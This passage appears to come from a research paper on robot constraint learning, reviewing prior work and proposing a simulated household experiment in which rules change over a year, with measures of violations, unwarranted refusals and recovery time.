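Kim et al., Lindner et al. and Shah et al. all keep the true constraints fixed throughout their experiments, and Skalse et al. keep the order of their objectives fixed. Mronga and Kirchner compared learned weights with strict priorities on a two-armed robot, but they estimated both from the same demonstrations, and nobody's priorities changed. These results therefore can't show which approach adapts better to change.

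A direct test could use a simulated household with ten errands and a year of recordings. In week 10 the carpet becomes forbidden. In week 25 it is allowed again. In week 40 a blocked hallway forces a choice between two rules. The comparison would include

- a constraint learned from all recordings so far;
- the same method with a moving window, and with change-point detection;
- a constraint that people can correct through comparisons or interventions;
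- a hand-written order with thresholds, which a person may edit.

The last two need human time, so each approach should get the same number of minutes a week, including time spent recording demonstrations. Otherwise the written order could do better simply because an attentive editor maintained it, or worse because nobody was allowed to change it. The editors should also learn about the change as a real family would, and some should notice it late.

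The main measures would be how often the robot breaks the rule in force that week, how often it refuses something the rule allows, and how long each approach takes to recover after the rule changes. Reporting only violations would favour a robot that does nothing. Each approach would need about 435 independent runs to detect a difference between violation rates of 5% and 10% with 80% power at the 5% significance level, a number that is easy to reach in simulation.

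Simulated experts follow a new rule immediately and without exception, so the change is easy to detect. A second stage should therefore record people who hear about a new rule halfway through and sometimes forget it.
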